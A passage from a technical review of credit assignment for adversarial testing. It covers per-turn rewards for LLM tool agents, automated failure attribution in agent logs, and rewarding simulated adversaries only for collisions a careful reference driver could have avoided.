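To exchange an item, the agent has to look up the customer, retrieve the order, find the replacement and record the exchange. Only the last step changes the database, so the checker can register progress only there. In 98 per cent of conversations, all the progress fell on a single turn, while success took a chain of five to eight tool calls. Progress-targeted credit therefore went to the final step and left out the lookups that made it possible.

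Zhou and colleagues summarise this with the ratio

$$V_d = \frac{k}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of necessary steps and $k$ is how many of them the checker can assess separately. Here $k$ is 1 and $C$ is 5 to 8, so the ratio is between 0.12 and 0.20. A checker that compares only states of a database can't assess lookups, so without extra information the ratio can't exceed the share of steps that change something. In BFCL V3, which checks the state after every turn, it was still only about 0.4.

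They then varied the ratio in a small artificial task with 12 turns. Each turn in a hidden subset had one correct action, which counted only if every earlier action in the subset was also correct. Uniform credit scored 0.53 regardless of how many of these necessary steps the checker could assess separately. Targeted credit scored 0.10 when the checker could assess none of them separately and 0.89 when it could assess them all. Targeted credit overtook uniform credit at a ratio of about 0.81, and the crossover stayed between 0.75 and 0.91 for chains of 4 to 10 steps.

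The crossover did not appear in the real agent. Targeted credit did no better than uniform credit, even when the benchmark's correct answers revealed which lookups were right. The 0.8 figure therefore describes the artificial task and doesn't give testers a threshold for choosing a method.

### Is it the spread or the amount?

In the main comparison, the uniform version gave every turn the full advantage, whereas the targeted versions divided one advantage among the turns. Uniform credit was therefore larger in total as well as more evenly spread. A cap on the size of each update limited the effect of this difference, and a further experiment gave every version the same total credit. That experiment used ToolACE-2-8B, a model from a different family, with 20 seeds on BFCL V3.

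| Turns that share the credit | Success rate compared with all turns sharing equally |
|---|---|
| One | −0.048 |
| About three, visible to the checker | −0.017 |
| About three, at random | −0.003 |
| All tool calls, about five or six | +0.010 |

Putting all the credit on one turn was clearly harmful. The deficit for three visible turns is not statistically significant, and three random turns did as well as all of them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against crediting a single turn than for requiring credit to cover the whole chain. Ordinary uniform credit, which gives every turn the full advantage, scored 0.033 higher than the equal-share version and 0.081 higher than the single turn, so about two fifths of its lead over the single turn came from giving more credit in total.

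Some targeted schemes do credit earlier steps. Reward-to-go, for example, credits each turn with all the progress that comes after it. It had the highest average of eight versions in a five-seed test on BFCL V3, although its lead over equal sharing could be due to chance. In case 1, where B blocks the lane and A brakes later, this rule would give B credit for drawing level even if the only measurable progress came when A braked.

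### Does the result apply to adversaries?

All of these comparisons stop after a single policy update. Zhou and colleagues stopped there because each copy would then collect different conversations, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the credit rule. The comparisons therefore don't show whether the early deficit grows, shrinks or disappears over a full training run. The small number of seeds in the main experiment is a lesser concern, since the deficit reappeared in ToolACE-2-8B, at 0.048 over 32 seeds.

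The agents also succeeded far more often than most adversaries do. The untrained Qwen3-14B completed about 37 per cent of its tasks. With a Llama model that completed only 2 per cent, there was no usable difference between the credit rules, because too few of its attempts produced a training signal. Adversaries that cause one failure in 1,000 runs succeed only a twentieth as often as that Llama model.

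Case 1 also differs from the shop agent's task in the share of steps that are necessary. Most of the shop agent's tool calls were necessary, so uniform credit rewarded few irrelevant ones. In case 1, only two of the 300 choices are decisive, and uniform credit would reward the other 298 as well. In another version of the artificial task, the targeted method could credit three turns, and it beat uniform credit only when three were enough to cover every necessary turn. Case 1 would meet that condition if a tester could identify both decisive choices.

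### Where per-turn rewards did help

In the two-turn search experiment, Wei and colleagues trained an agent with each kind of reward and averaged the training curves over ten runs. The agent trained with per-turn rewards answered 50 per cent of the validation questions exactly right, and the agent trained with the delayed reward answered 33 per cent. The agent trained with the terminal reward answered none and made no successful searches.

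Their method, MT-GRPO, compares searches with searches and answers with answers. If $A^I$ is the advantage of the search and $A^O$ is the advantage of the final answer, the two turns receive

$$A_{\text{search}} = A^I + \alpha A^O, \qquad A_{\text{answer}} = A^O$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The search therefore earns credit for its own quality and some of the credit for a correct answer.

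This does not contradict the shop experiment, because each turn there had its own reward. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, the ratio was 1, well above the crossover in their artificial task. The search rewards also added information that the final answer didn't contain, but that information can't explain the whole gain, because the delayed reward included it too. The rise from 33 to 50 per cent came from when and how the agent received it.

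The number of attempts MT-GRPO needs grows exponentially with the number of turns in a conversation. It samples a new group of size $G$ at every turn except the last, so a conversation of $K$ turns needs $G^{K-1}$ complete attempts. With groups of eight, two turns need 8 attempts, but five turns need 4,096. All attempts must also have the same number of turns. Wei and colleagues report that per-turn rewards also helped PPO, which doesn't need these branching samples because it estimates advantages with a critic.

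*TAMTRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes credit for each turn using a better-informed copy of the model. The agent reads a long document in sections, rewrites a short memory after each one, and then answers a question from the memory alone. During training, a "teacher" copy is given only the passages that annotators marked as relevant. The credit for a turn is the average probability that the teacher assigns to the words the agent wrote, rescaled to between 0 and 1 and multiplied by the final result.

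An attempt with a wrong answer therefore earns 0 at every turn. Training can encourage some turns of a correct attempt and discourage others, because the method compares all the turns in a group. Suppose one correct attempt has turns worth 0.8 and 0.2, and one incorrect attempt has two turns worth 0. The average of the four turns is 0.25, so the turn worth 0.2 gets a negative advantage even though the attempt succeeded. Wang and colleagues report better results than strong alternatives across seven benchmarks, using models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters.

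Every turn received a score here as well, and the scores again depended on more than the verdict, in this case the annotators' marks. An adversarial tester rarely has such marks, because the tester runs the test to find out which moments matter. One possible substitute is to have a language model read the log of a failed run and name the turn responsible.

### Can a model find the decisive step in a log?

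Researchers call this task automated failure attribution. The Who&When benchmark, released in 2025, provides logs from teams of language-model agents that failed at a task, with labels for the agent and the step responsible. According to *AgenTracer*, the best reasoning models at the time were generally less than 10 per cent accurate at attributing failures.

Newer models do considerably better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on the benchmark's automatically generated logs, which average 9 steps, and its hand-crafted logs, which average 29. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

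| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 | 51 | 57 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 52 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 43 | 68 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 | 46 | 79 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 51 | 82 | 36 |

A random guess at the step would be right about 11 per cent of the time on a 9-step log and 3 per cent on a 29-step log. The models do much better, but on long logs they still name the wrong step more often than the right one. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs. With sets of that size, the best and worst step scores on long logs would be only four logs apart, so the ranking of the models means little.

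Zheng and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of each of seven much smaller models to pick out the faulty step. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier was right on 48 per cent of the short logs, while the model itself was right on 14 per cent with the best of three prompts. The researchers infer that the models' activations contain more information about the failure than their answers do. However, the classifier was trained on labelled logs and the prompted model was not, so some of the gap may arise because the classifier learned where faulty steps usually occur.

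### What counts as the decisive step

Some of the disagreement between models and labels may come from how the responsible error is defined. Zheng and colleagues look for the earliest error that caused the failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent makes a mistake and a second agent, whose job is to check for mistakes, misses it, they hold the second agent responsible.

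In case 1, the first definition would select B's arrival at step 40 and the second would select A's braking at step 95. Neither shows that the crash needed both. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several steps in a run to have contributed to the failure. Human experts don't fully agree either. Before discussing the difficult cases, Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

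An exact checker can replace some of this judgement. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replays tool calls on an earlier version of the shop benchmark and finds the first change to the database after which the correct actions no longer lead to the right result. Such a change exists only if the agent did something harmful. If it just left out a necessary action, the paper labels the point where the agent gave up.

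Coarser questions are easier to judge. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, the question was whether a failure in a software task was the agent's fault or came from a defect in the task. An automated judge that could run code reached an agreement score of 0.83, close to the 0.93 between human annotators.

### More information and reruns

Logs often omit information needed to attribute a failure. Chen and colleagues found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of the 184 Who&When failures from the agents' outputs alone. They collected 220 new failures from three agent systems and recorded everything each agent received as well as what it wrote. An automated judge that could search these full records identified the right agent in 66 per cent of cases and the right step in 30 per cent. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54 and 17 per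 cent. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models might do better.

They also let the judge rerun the system from the steps it suspected, much as a driving simulator can be restarted mid-run. This raised step accuracy only from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, or about seven more logs. The judge reran the system only from steps it had already proposed, so it could rule out a wrong candidate but couldn't find a step it had overlooked. Language-model agents also don't always respond the same way twice, so a single rerun is less conclusive than in an exact simulator.

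### When the answer is in the wording

Another way to get reliable labels is to cause failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark keeps a run only if the error turned success into failure. The label therefore comes from a counterfactual comparison, much like leave-one-out credit, rather than from an annotator's opinion.

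Injected errors can be easy to spot for the wrong reasons, such as their wording. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately, so it couldn't compare a claim with anything earlier in the log. It still found the injected error in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95 per cent of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, an older model that read the whole log, was right on 59 per cent of the 311 runs.

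In 310 of those 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the injected error, a side effect of how the benchmark's creators had resumed the run. Xu and Gao trained judges on these labels, and the judges scored almost 100 per cent. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of judges without this training fell by at most 9.

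On the AFTraj benchmark, the word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50 per cent overall. The classifier led 66 to 48 per cent on injected errors but trailed 20 to 55 per cent on failures the agents had produced themselves. These two groups also came from different kinds of task, so the source of the error may not explain the whole reversal. Still, the reversal is a reason to doubt very high scores on injected errors. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs in *Who&When Pro* because attribution scores on them are already close to the maximum, and cues in the wording may be part of the reason.

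Training on artificial failures can still produce a useful judge. *AgenTracer* used injected faults and counterfactual replays to train a model with 8 billion parameters, which beat much larger models from 2025 by up to 18 per cent on Who&When.

### Could a judge's answer serve as a reward?

An adversary could receive its reward at the turn that a judge names. Suppose the judge names the decisive step in 35 per cent of 29-step logs, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other 28 steps. Over many failures, the decisive step would get an average credit of 0.35, about 15 times the roughly 0.023 that each other step would get. The adversary could therefore learn something even from an unreliable judge.

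That calculation holds only if the judge's mistakes are scattered. A judge that has learned to look for a particular cue, as in Xu and Gao's experiment, repeats the same kind of mistake, and more data would only reinforce credit for the wrong turn. Rewarding one named turn also concentrates credit in the way Zhou and colleagues found harmful, and in a failure like case 1 it would give either A or B no credit. A tester could reduce both risks by giving every turn some credit and adding a bonus to the turn the judge names. The tester could then check whether the same bonus on random turns works just as well.

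## Which failures count against the tested system?

The methods for dividing credit all trace a failure to the adversaries and actions that caused it, but none of them checks whether the tested car could have done better. If C swerves into the side of the tested car, removing C prevents the crash, so leave-one-out credit and the Shapley value both give C a full reward of 1. C did cause the crash, but developers learn nothing about their software from it, because no driver could have avoided it.

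Testers who want evidence of faults can restrict what the adversaries may do, or they can check whether a competent driver would have crashed in the same situation. Wachi's personal reward is a mild restriction.

### Rules the adversary must keep

Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, made the reward depend on a list of rules for the adversary, ranked by importance. They wrote these rules, and the specification of the tested car, in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. For example, the requirement to stay at least 4.7 metres from the car ahead throughout a run of length $T$ is

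$$\psi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}(d \ge 4.7)$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $d$ is the distance. A run also receives a score, called its robustness, for how clearly it keeps or breaks a formula. In the usual definition, the score for breaking this one is 4.7 minus the smallest distance during the run. If the cars come within 4.2 metres, the score is 0.5, and if they never come closer than 6.7 metres, it is −2.

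The adversary receives nothing until the last step. The paper's plus and minus signs are inconsistent, but if $b$ is the largest size a score can have, the intended reward is

$$R_T = \begin{cases} \rho(\neg\psi) & \text{if the adversary kept every rule} \\ -M b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\rho(\neg\psi)$ is the score for breaking the specification, and $M$ is the number of rules at or below the most important rule that the adversary broke. Suppose $b$ is 10 and the rules, from most to least important, are not to drive backwards, not to run a red light and not to speed.

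| What happens in the run | Rules broken | $M$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars come within 4.2 metres | none | – | 0.5 |
| Cars stay 6.7 metres apart | none | – | −2 |
| Collision | speeding | 1 | −10 |
| Collision | red light and speeding | 2 | −20 |
| Collision | driving backwards | 3 | −30 |

Qin and colleagues prove that, of two runs that break rules, the one whose most important broken rule ranks lower on the list always gets a higher score. This is because a rule higher on the list has more rules below it, so $M$ is larger. An adversary therefore can't make up for driving backwards by keeping to the speed limit. The proof doesn't cover runs that keep every rule, but their scores can't fall below $-b$, so a run that breaks a rule never gets a higher score than one that keeps them all.

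The penalty does little to help the adversary learn to obey the rules. It is the same whether the adversary speeds for one step or for the whole run, and, like the failure signal, it comes only at the end. Qin and colleagues suggest treating several adversaries as one agent that chooses all their actions. But then, if B speeds, the penalty also discourages whatever A and C were doing.

The method was tested in the CARLA simulator with one adversarial car at a time. In a lane-change test, the adversary had to be ahead of the tested car when merging, because otherwise it could always cause a sideways crash. The adversary caused collisions in 71 per cent of episodes after 106 training episodes and in 76 per cent after 371. In another test, the adversary tried to make the tested car run a red light. It drove through the junction on yellow and drew the tested car after it, which was still in the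 junction when the light turned red. This worked in 60 to 64 per cent of episodes.

In the third test, an adversary restricted to set speed limits made a cruise controller break its specification in about 55 per cent of episodes. That controller was an easy target because it aimed for a distance of 4.7 metres between the two front bumpers and failed as soon as the distance fell below that. The cars were 4.54 metres long, so it was trying to drive 16 centimetres behind the car in front.

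Rules on the adversary don't guarantee that a failure is the tested car's fault. An adversary that merges just far enough ahead and then brakes hard may obey every rule and still leave the tested car no way to avoid a collision.

### A penalty for harsh driving

Liu and colleagues tried to build responsibility into the reward. Their Hazard Arbitration Reward gives an attacker 10 points for a collision and subtracts 10.5 for harsh driving, which they define as changing lanes or exceeding an acceleration threshold. An attacker that cuts in and causes a crash therefore ends up with −0.5 points before the small distance reward.

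The penalty depends only on the kind of action, not the situation. A smooth lane change with plenty of room gets the same penalty as a last-moment swerve, so the attackers have no incentive to test whether the car copes badly with ordinary merging. In case 1, where B blocks a lane and A brakes hard, A's penalty for braking would exceed its reward for the crash. The attackers still learned a gentler version. Against one driver trained by deep reinforcement learning, one attacker drove in front of the tested car and another drove beside it. The tested car tried to overtake by squeezing between them and crashed.

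The results against this driver are also better evidence of cooperation among attackers than the earlier results against the planner. On the highway, one attacker succeeded in 14 per cent of runs and three succeeded in 58 per cent, whereas three independent attackers would have succeeded in about 36 per cent. In the merging scenario, three attackers succeeded in 31 per cent of runs, compared with 19 per cent if they were independent. At the roundabout, three attackers did slightly worse than independent attackers would have.

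Liu and colleagues treat the attack success rate as the rate of accidents for which the tested car is responsible. They support this with examples in which the other cars did nothing aggressive, judging responsibility by common sense. They did not check how many of the remaining collisions a better driver could have avoided.

### Putting a careful driver in the tested car's place

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, from May 2026, makes that check with a method called CARS. After a collision, it keeps the adversary's path as it was and runs the scene again with a reference driver in place of the tested system. If $C$ is 1 for a run with a collision and 0 for a run without one, the collision counts against the tested system when

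$$C(\text{tested system}) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad C(\text{reference driver}) = 0$$

The standard for the reference comes from UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping and compares such systems with a "careful and competent" human driver. The main reference is the regulation's fuzzy safety model, which brakes harder as the danger increases. It reacts after 0.75 seconds, then increases its braking gradually, up to 6 metres per second squared. From 20 metres per second, it needs about 53 metres to stop. The other two references are a Japanese driver model and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the formal rules mentioned earlier.

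CARS uses one adversary at a time. At every step, a classifier ranks the surrounding cars by threat, and another car takes over as the adversary if it ranks first for five steps in a row. The adversary changed in this way in 12 to 16 per cent of runs. Its motion comes from a generative model trained on recorded traffic and then adjusted by reinforcement learning.

The researchers applied the same check to the collisions from three other methods. STRIVE and SafeSim use learned models of traffic, and Bezier-CAT sends a car along a curve to intercept the tested car. The middle columns show the percentage of collisions that each reference driver would have avoided. The last column shows the average share of time steps at which the adversary's motion exceeded physical limits. The approximate totals are calculated from the number of avoidable collisions that the paper gives for each method.

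| Method | Collisions | Fuzzy model | Japanese model | Formal rules | Infeasible motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 410 | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% |
| SafeSim | 29 | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| Bezier-CAT | 570 | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| CARS, simpler motion model | 62 | 45.2% | 35.5% | 53.2% | 27.4% |
| CARS | 408 | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

All three reference drivers would have avoided 73.8 per cent of the CARS collisions, and 2.2 per cent would have happened with any of them. SafeSim's figure is based on only 29 collisions, so its true share could easily be 15 points higher or lower, but an error of that size would not remove the difference.

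The paper's stated aim is attributable collisions, but its reward has no term for attribution. The adversary earns points for approaching the tested car from ahead or behind, for closing in from the side and for hitting it, and loses points for taking too long. The researchers apply the reference drivers only afterwards. The share is probably high because this adversary moves gently and approaches over a long period, which gives a careful driver time to brake. When the researchers replaced the motion model with a simpler one, the adversary's movements became much less plausible and the share fell by half.

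The reference drivers can only slow down along the tested car's original path. Any collision that braking would have prevented was avoidable, but steering might have prevented some of the others. The paper proves that the 88.7 per cent is therefore a lower limit on the share of avoidable collisions. This limitation matters more where cars meet at an angle. With the same adversary, the fuzzy model would have avoided 76.4 per cent of the collisions in recorded highway traffic from China, but only 57.5 per cent at a German roundabout.

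An avoidable crash also isn't necessarily one for which the tested car is legally at fault. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020), an earlier attempt to pick out avoidable collisions, reports rare cases in which another car strangely left its course and headed for the tested car. A careful driver might brake in time, and the definition in CARS would then count the crash against the tested system even though the other car behaved so badly.

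### One car that may collide

*KG-ASG*, also from May 2026, promises "attribution" as well, but it attributes the crash to one of the adversaries. Its single-collider rule covers the primary adversary and up to two supporting vehicles. For a set of adversaries $V$ that includes the supporting vehicles $B$, the rule is

$$\sum_{j \in V} \mathbb{1}[j \text{ hits the tested car}] \le 1, \qquad \mathbb{1}[j \text{ hits the tested car}] = 0 \text{ for every } j \in B$$

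A 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on 1,500 examples chooses the collision type and assigns the roles. The method then picks each car's path from a list of candidates and rejects scenes that break the single-collider rule or in which a car leaves the road or ignores traffic signals.

On recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, 92.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded, and in 92.2 per cent of scenes the primary adversary alone hit the tested car without breaking the road or signal rules. In a version without the language model, 93.0 per cent of the attacks succeeded, but several cars collided in 43.6 per cent of scenes. The rule therefore makes crashes much easier to interpret while barely lowering the success rate.

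In these tests, however, the tested car only replayed its recorded path and could not react, so a collision is not evidence that it drove badly. The attacks succeeded much less often against controllers that can brake or steer. After each failed attack, the method could analyze how the controller had escaped and try again, up to five times.

| Controller of the tested car | Without retries | With up to five retries |
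|---|---|---|
| Car-following rule (IDM) | 47.4% | 55.4% |
| Cruise control | 44.6% | 51.8% |
| "Expert" controller | 39.0% | 53.0% |

The retries make it harder to tell whether the controller was at fault. If the tested car escaped by braking early, the next attempt exposes the danger later and leaves less room to brake. If it steered away, the next attempt blocks that route. With enough retries, these changes lead towards a crash no driver could avoid. *KG-ASG* has no reference driver, so its results don't show how many of the additional collisions were unavoidable.

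Of the two 2026 methods, CARS judges the tested car but has only one active adversary and leaves coordinated attacks to future work. *KG-ASG* coordinates several adversaries but doesn't judge the tested car. A natural next step would be to run a reference driver through the collisions from *KG-ASG*.

### The verdict depends on the reference

The reference drivers in CARS disagree about roughly a quarter of its collisions. Other definitions of an avoidable collision can differ even more. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) looks only at the last two seconds before impact. It calls a collision avoidable if at any moment in that period the tested car had 5 metres of free space to the side, or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance

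$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5$$

where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. At 20 metres per second, this comes to about 32 metres, because the formula allows no time to react.

Suppose an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at that speed, with no room to the side. The car had more than 32 metres, so under this definition the crash was avoidable. The fuzzy model needs 53 metres and would have crashed too, so in CARS the crash doesn't count.

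The verdicts can also excuse careless driving by the tested car. Suppose it follows another car at 20 metres per second with a gap of 10 metres, and the car ahead brakes hard. The tested car never had 32 metres of clear road in the last two seconds, so the crash counts as unavoidable, again assuming there was no room to the side. A careful driver would have been further back and could have stopped.

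In Case 2, A brakes and B cuts into the same gap at step 95. Whether the crash counts against the tested car again depends on when the reference driver takes over. The case is designed so that the tested car cannot escape from step 95 onwards, so a reference driver who takes over then also crashes, but one who drives from the first step and keeps a longer gap may avoid the crash. Testers therefore need to decide how far back the tested car's responsibility goes, as well as how good a driver it has to match.

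*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) similarly found that its estimate of how often a skilled, attentive human could prevent a collision depended strongly on the driver model. The paper suggests checking such models against real people in a driving simulator and against accident data.

### Rewarding only attributable failures

The check in CARS could become part of the adversaries' reward. The terminal signal would be

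$$R = C(\text{tested system}) \times \big[1 - C(\text{reference driver})\big]$$

so that a crash earns 1 only if the reference driver avoids it. If C rams the tested car and the reference driver can't escape either, C gets nothing. Leave-one-out credit and Shapley values would work as before, except that each rerun that ends in a crash would need a second run with the reference driver.

Rewarding only failures attributable to the tested car makes the reward even rarer. If the car fails in 1 run out of 1,000 and only 7.3 per cent of those failures are attributable, as with STRIVE, the adversaries receive a reward about once in 14,000 runs. Testers could start by rewarding all collisions and require attributability once collisions are common, but adversaries that have learned to ram may then have to unlearn it.

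Adversaries trained on this reward would also search for the reference driver's peculiarities. If the reference driver reacts faster than any human could, the adversaries will find crashes that only such reactions prevent. Filtering the collisions afterwards, as CARS does, avoids this problem because the adversary is never trained on whether the reference driver would have avoided the crash.

As with the earlier reruns, the result also depends on whether the adversary repeats its recorded movements. If it does, the rerun shows whether a careful driver would have survived this particular attack. To find out whether the adversary could also beat a careful driver, testers would have to let it respond to the reference driver and then compare the two failure rates.

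### What a failure rate under attack measures

A high failure rate under attack depends partly on the adversary. In a small grid game used by Qin and colleagues, a trained adversary caught the tested agent from 68 per cent of starting positions, while adversaries that moved at random caught the same agent from about 10 per cent. The lane-change adversary's success rate against the same car rose from 71 to 76 per cent with more training.

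A low failure rate is weak evidence of safety for the same reason. One driver that Liu and colleagues tested never failed against a single attacker in the merging scenario, but it failed in 3.2 per cent of runs against two attackers and 4.2 per cent against three. The single attacker either had not found the driver's weakness or could not exploit it alone.

Liu and colleagues compare drivers by attack success rate, which they say indicates a driver's "risk factor". This comparison can show which driver resists these attackers better, but not which is safer on the road, because it ignores how often the dangerous situations occur. Suppose one car fails in 30 per cent of attacks, all of which depend on a situation that arises once in a million kilometres. A second car fails in only 10 per cent, but the attacks on it depend on a situation that arises once every thousand kilometres. If road users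 behaved like the adversaries whenever these situations arose, the first car would crash 0.3 times per million kilometres and the second 100 times. Importance sampling, described earlier, can convert results under attack into a crash rate on the road, but only if the testers know how likely real drivers are to behave as the adversaries did.

The share of collisions that are attributable to the tested car mainly measures how well the adversaries choose their attacks, so a high share isn't necessarily good or bad news for the car. Suppose adversaries cause 100 collisions, of which 90 are avoidable. If the developers fix half of the avoidable ones, 45 avoidable and 10 unavoidable collisions remain. The attributable share falls only from 90 to 82 per cent, although the number of avoidable collisions has halved. To track the car's progress, testers need the number of attributable collisions per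 run, with the same adversaries each time.

### Should unavoidable collisions count too?

Some researchers leave out unavoidable collisions. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024), for example, excludes from its analysis every run that contains one. But these runs are worth keeping, because people are hurt in a crash whoever caused it, and a car that can't avoid an impact can still reduce its severity. A car that hits an obstacle at 5 metres per second has one ninth of the kinetic energy it would have at 15. Discarding the run hides the difference between a car that braked hard and one that didn't brake at all.

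The label may also be wrong because the reference driver can only brake or because the window is two seconds long. An automated car might react faster than a human, so judging it by a human standard could excuse crashes that better software would avoid. Real drivers do run red lights and swerve without looking, so a test with only well-behaved adversaries is incomplete.

Liu and colleagues reply that collecting failures the driving system wasn't responsible for makes it too conservative. If developers train a car on crashes it could not have prevented, it may learn to avoid other cars by crawling along or refusing to merge. The retraining experiment by Nie and colleagues found a trade-off of this kind, but it did not separate avoidable from unavoidable attacks, so we can't tell which kind made the planner more cautious.

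Another reason to treat unavoidable collisions differently is that adversaries rewarded equally for every crash will mostly ram the tested car, as Wachi's did without a personal reward. The test will then contain few of the failures that developers could fix. Testers could reward the adversaries only for attributable failures and still record unavoidable collisions, scoring each one by how much faster the tested car was going at impact than the reference driver would have been.

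## What does each way of dividing credit cost, and where does it mislead?

After testers decide which failures earn a reward, they must choose how to divide it. Some methods need a simulator that can repeat an episode with adversaries removed. Others work from recorded episodes, but their errors are harder to detect. The table compares the methods for a test with ten adversaries.

| Method | Extra simulation | What the simulator must allow | Can the best policy change? | Typical error |
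|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | none | nothing special | no | rewards bystanders |
| Contributor identification, up to pairs | up to 55 reruns per failure | removing any group | yes | misses failures that need three or more adversaries |
| Leave-one-out credit | 10 reruns per failure | removing any one adversary | yes, unless the tester also reruns safe episodes | gives nothing when either of two actions was enough |
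| Exact Shapley value | 1,023 reruns per failure | removing any group | yes | can favour attacking alone |
| Learned critic (COMA) | none | nothing special | no | predicts badly when failures are few |
| Potential-based shaping | none, or one-step branches for a counterfactual potential | nothing special, or branching mid-run | no, if the potential is 0 at the end | a poor potential slows learning |
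| Return decomposition | none | nothing special | no, if all adversaries share rewards that add up to the outcome | credits events that merely accompany failures |
| Uniform spreading within a run | none | nothing special | no | rewards irrelevant steps |

The fourth column assumes that rewards aren't discounted and that the other adversaries' policies are fixed. When several adversaries learn at once, the guarantee for shaping is weaker. Kapoor and colleagues cite a result that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no adversary gains by changing its own policy alone. Some equilibria are poor, and shaping doesn't ensure that the adversaries reach a good one.

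### Counting the reruns

With ten adversaries, finding the contributors in one episode takes 10 reruns with single adversaries and at most 45 with pairs. The exact Shapley value needs the outcome for each of the 2¹⁰ possible groups. The original episode supplies one of them, which leaves 1,023 reruns.

| Method | Reruns per failure | Total if 1% of episodes fail | Total if 50% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
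| Leave-one-out | 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Contributors up to pairs | at most 55 | 5,500 | 275,000 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1,023 | 102,300 | 5,115,000 |

At the speed Koren and colleagues reported for DriveSim, an episode of 100 steps would take about 15 minutes, and training on one machine would take about 100 days. At a 1 per cent failure rate, leave-one-out credit would add 10 days, contributor identification up to 56 days and exact Shapley values nearly three years. Running 102,300 more episodes with a shared reward would take as long as computing the exact Shapley values, and would yield about 1,000 new failures instead of exact shares for the first 100 failures.

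Reruns take the most compute once the adversaries have learned to cause failures, which is also when each additional failure adds the least information. A tester could then rerun only a random sample, such as 100 failures in every 10,000 episodes. A learned critic has few failures to learn from at the start but thousands later, so it may make sense to begin with reruns and then switch to a critic, checking its predictions with an occasional rerun. This suggestion is based only on the compute and data each method requires, and it still needs an experimental test.

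Rerunning only the failures saves time, but it can change what the adversaries learn from leave-one-out credit. Suppose A and B cause a failure in 40 per cent of episodes if C stays back. If C drives close, it prevents all of those failures but causes new ones in another 30 per cent of episodes. Rerunning only the failing episodes gives C an average credit of 0.3 for driving close and 0 for staying back, so C learns to drive close and the failure rate drops. Rerunning the safe episodes too counts the failures C prevented, which lowers its average credit for driving close to −0.1. With ten adversaries, rerunning both kinds of episode takes 100,000 reruns whatever the failure rate. With the two-attacker limit that Nie and colleagues use, each episode needs only three comparison runs.

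### Sampling and learned substitutes

Sampling takes fewer reruns than calculating Shapley values exactly, but with ten adversaries the reduction is modest. The halving method described earlier takes at most four reruns per random order, so 100 orders take up to 400. Where that method fails, each order takes nine reruns, so 100 orders take 900, only slightly fewer than the exact calculation needs. The reduction is much larger with 20 adversaries, where an exact calculation takes over a million reruns per failure and 100 orders take between 500 and 1,900.

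Kapoor and colleagues warn that approximate Shapley values can miss subtle interactions between agents, especially when rewards are sparse. Their own network estimates each agent's contribution by sampling groups of agents, and it trains on stored episodes. In a test where B is always on the road, those episodes don't show what happens without B, so the network's estimate for that case is a guess. Rerunning the test without B would show the actual result.

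### When the simulator is random

A rerun is easy to interpret only if the missing adversary is the only difference between the two runs. Suppose the simulator draws new random numbers each time, and a certain crash recurs in 70 per cent of reruns even with every adversary present. Suppose also that adversary C has no effect on the crash. The tester reruns only runs that crashed, but 30 per cent of the reruns without C end safely. C therefore gets an average credit of 0.3 even though it did not affect the outcome.

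The tester can remove this bias by also rerunning the episode with everyone present and comparing the two reruns. The result is still noisy, and reducing the standard error of C's credit to 0.1 takes 42 runs of each kind. With ten adversaries, that means 462 reruns per failure instead of 10.

Reusing the original random seed avoids this noise if each car has its own stream of random numbers. If all the cars draw from one stream, removing B changes the numbers the others receive.

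Even then, the answer can depend on an arbitrary detail of the program. Suppose the tested car crashes in half of all runs whether or not A brakes, and the simulator decides each run by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. One program produces a crash whenever the number is below 0.5. Another produces one when the number is below 0.5 if A brakes, and above 0.5 if A doesn't. Both give the same crash rates. But if A braked and the car crashed, the car would have crashed without the braking under the first program and not under the second.

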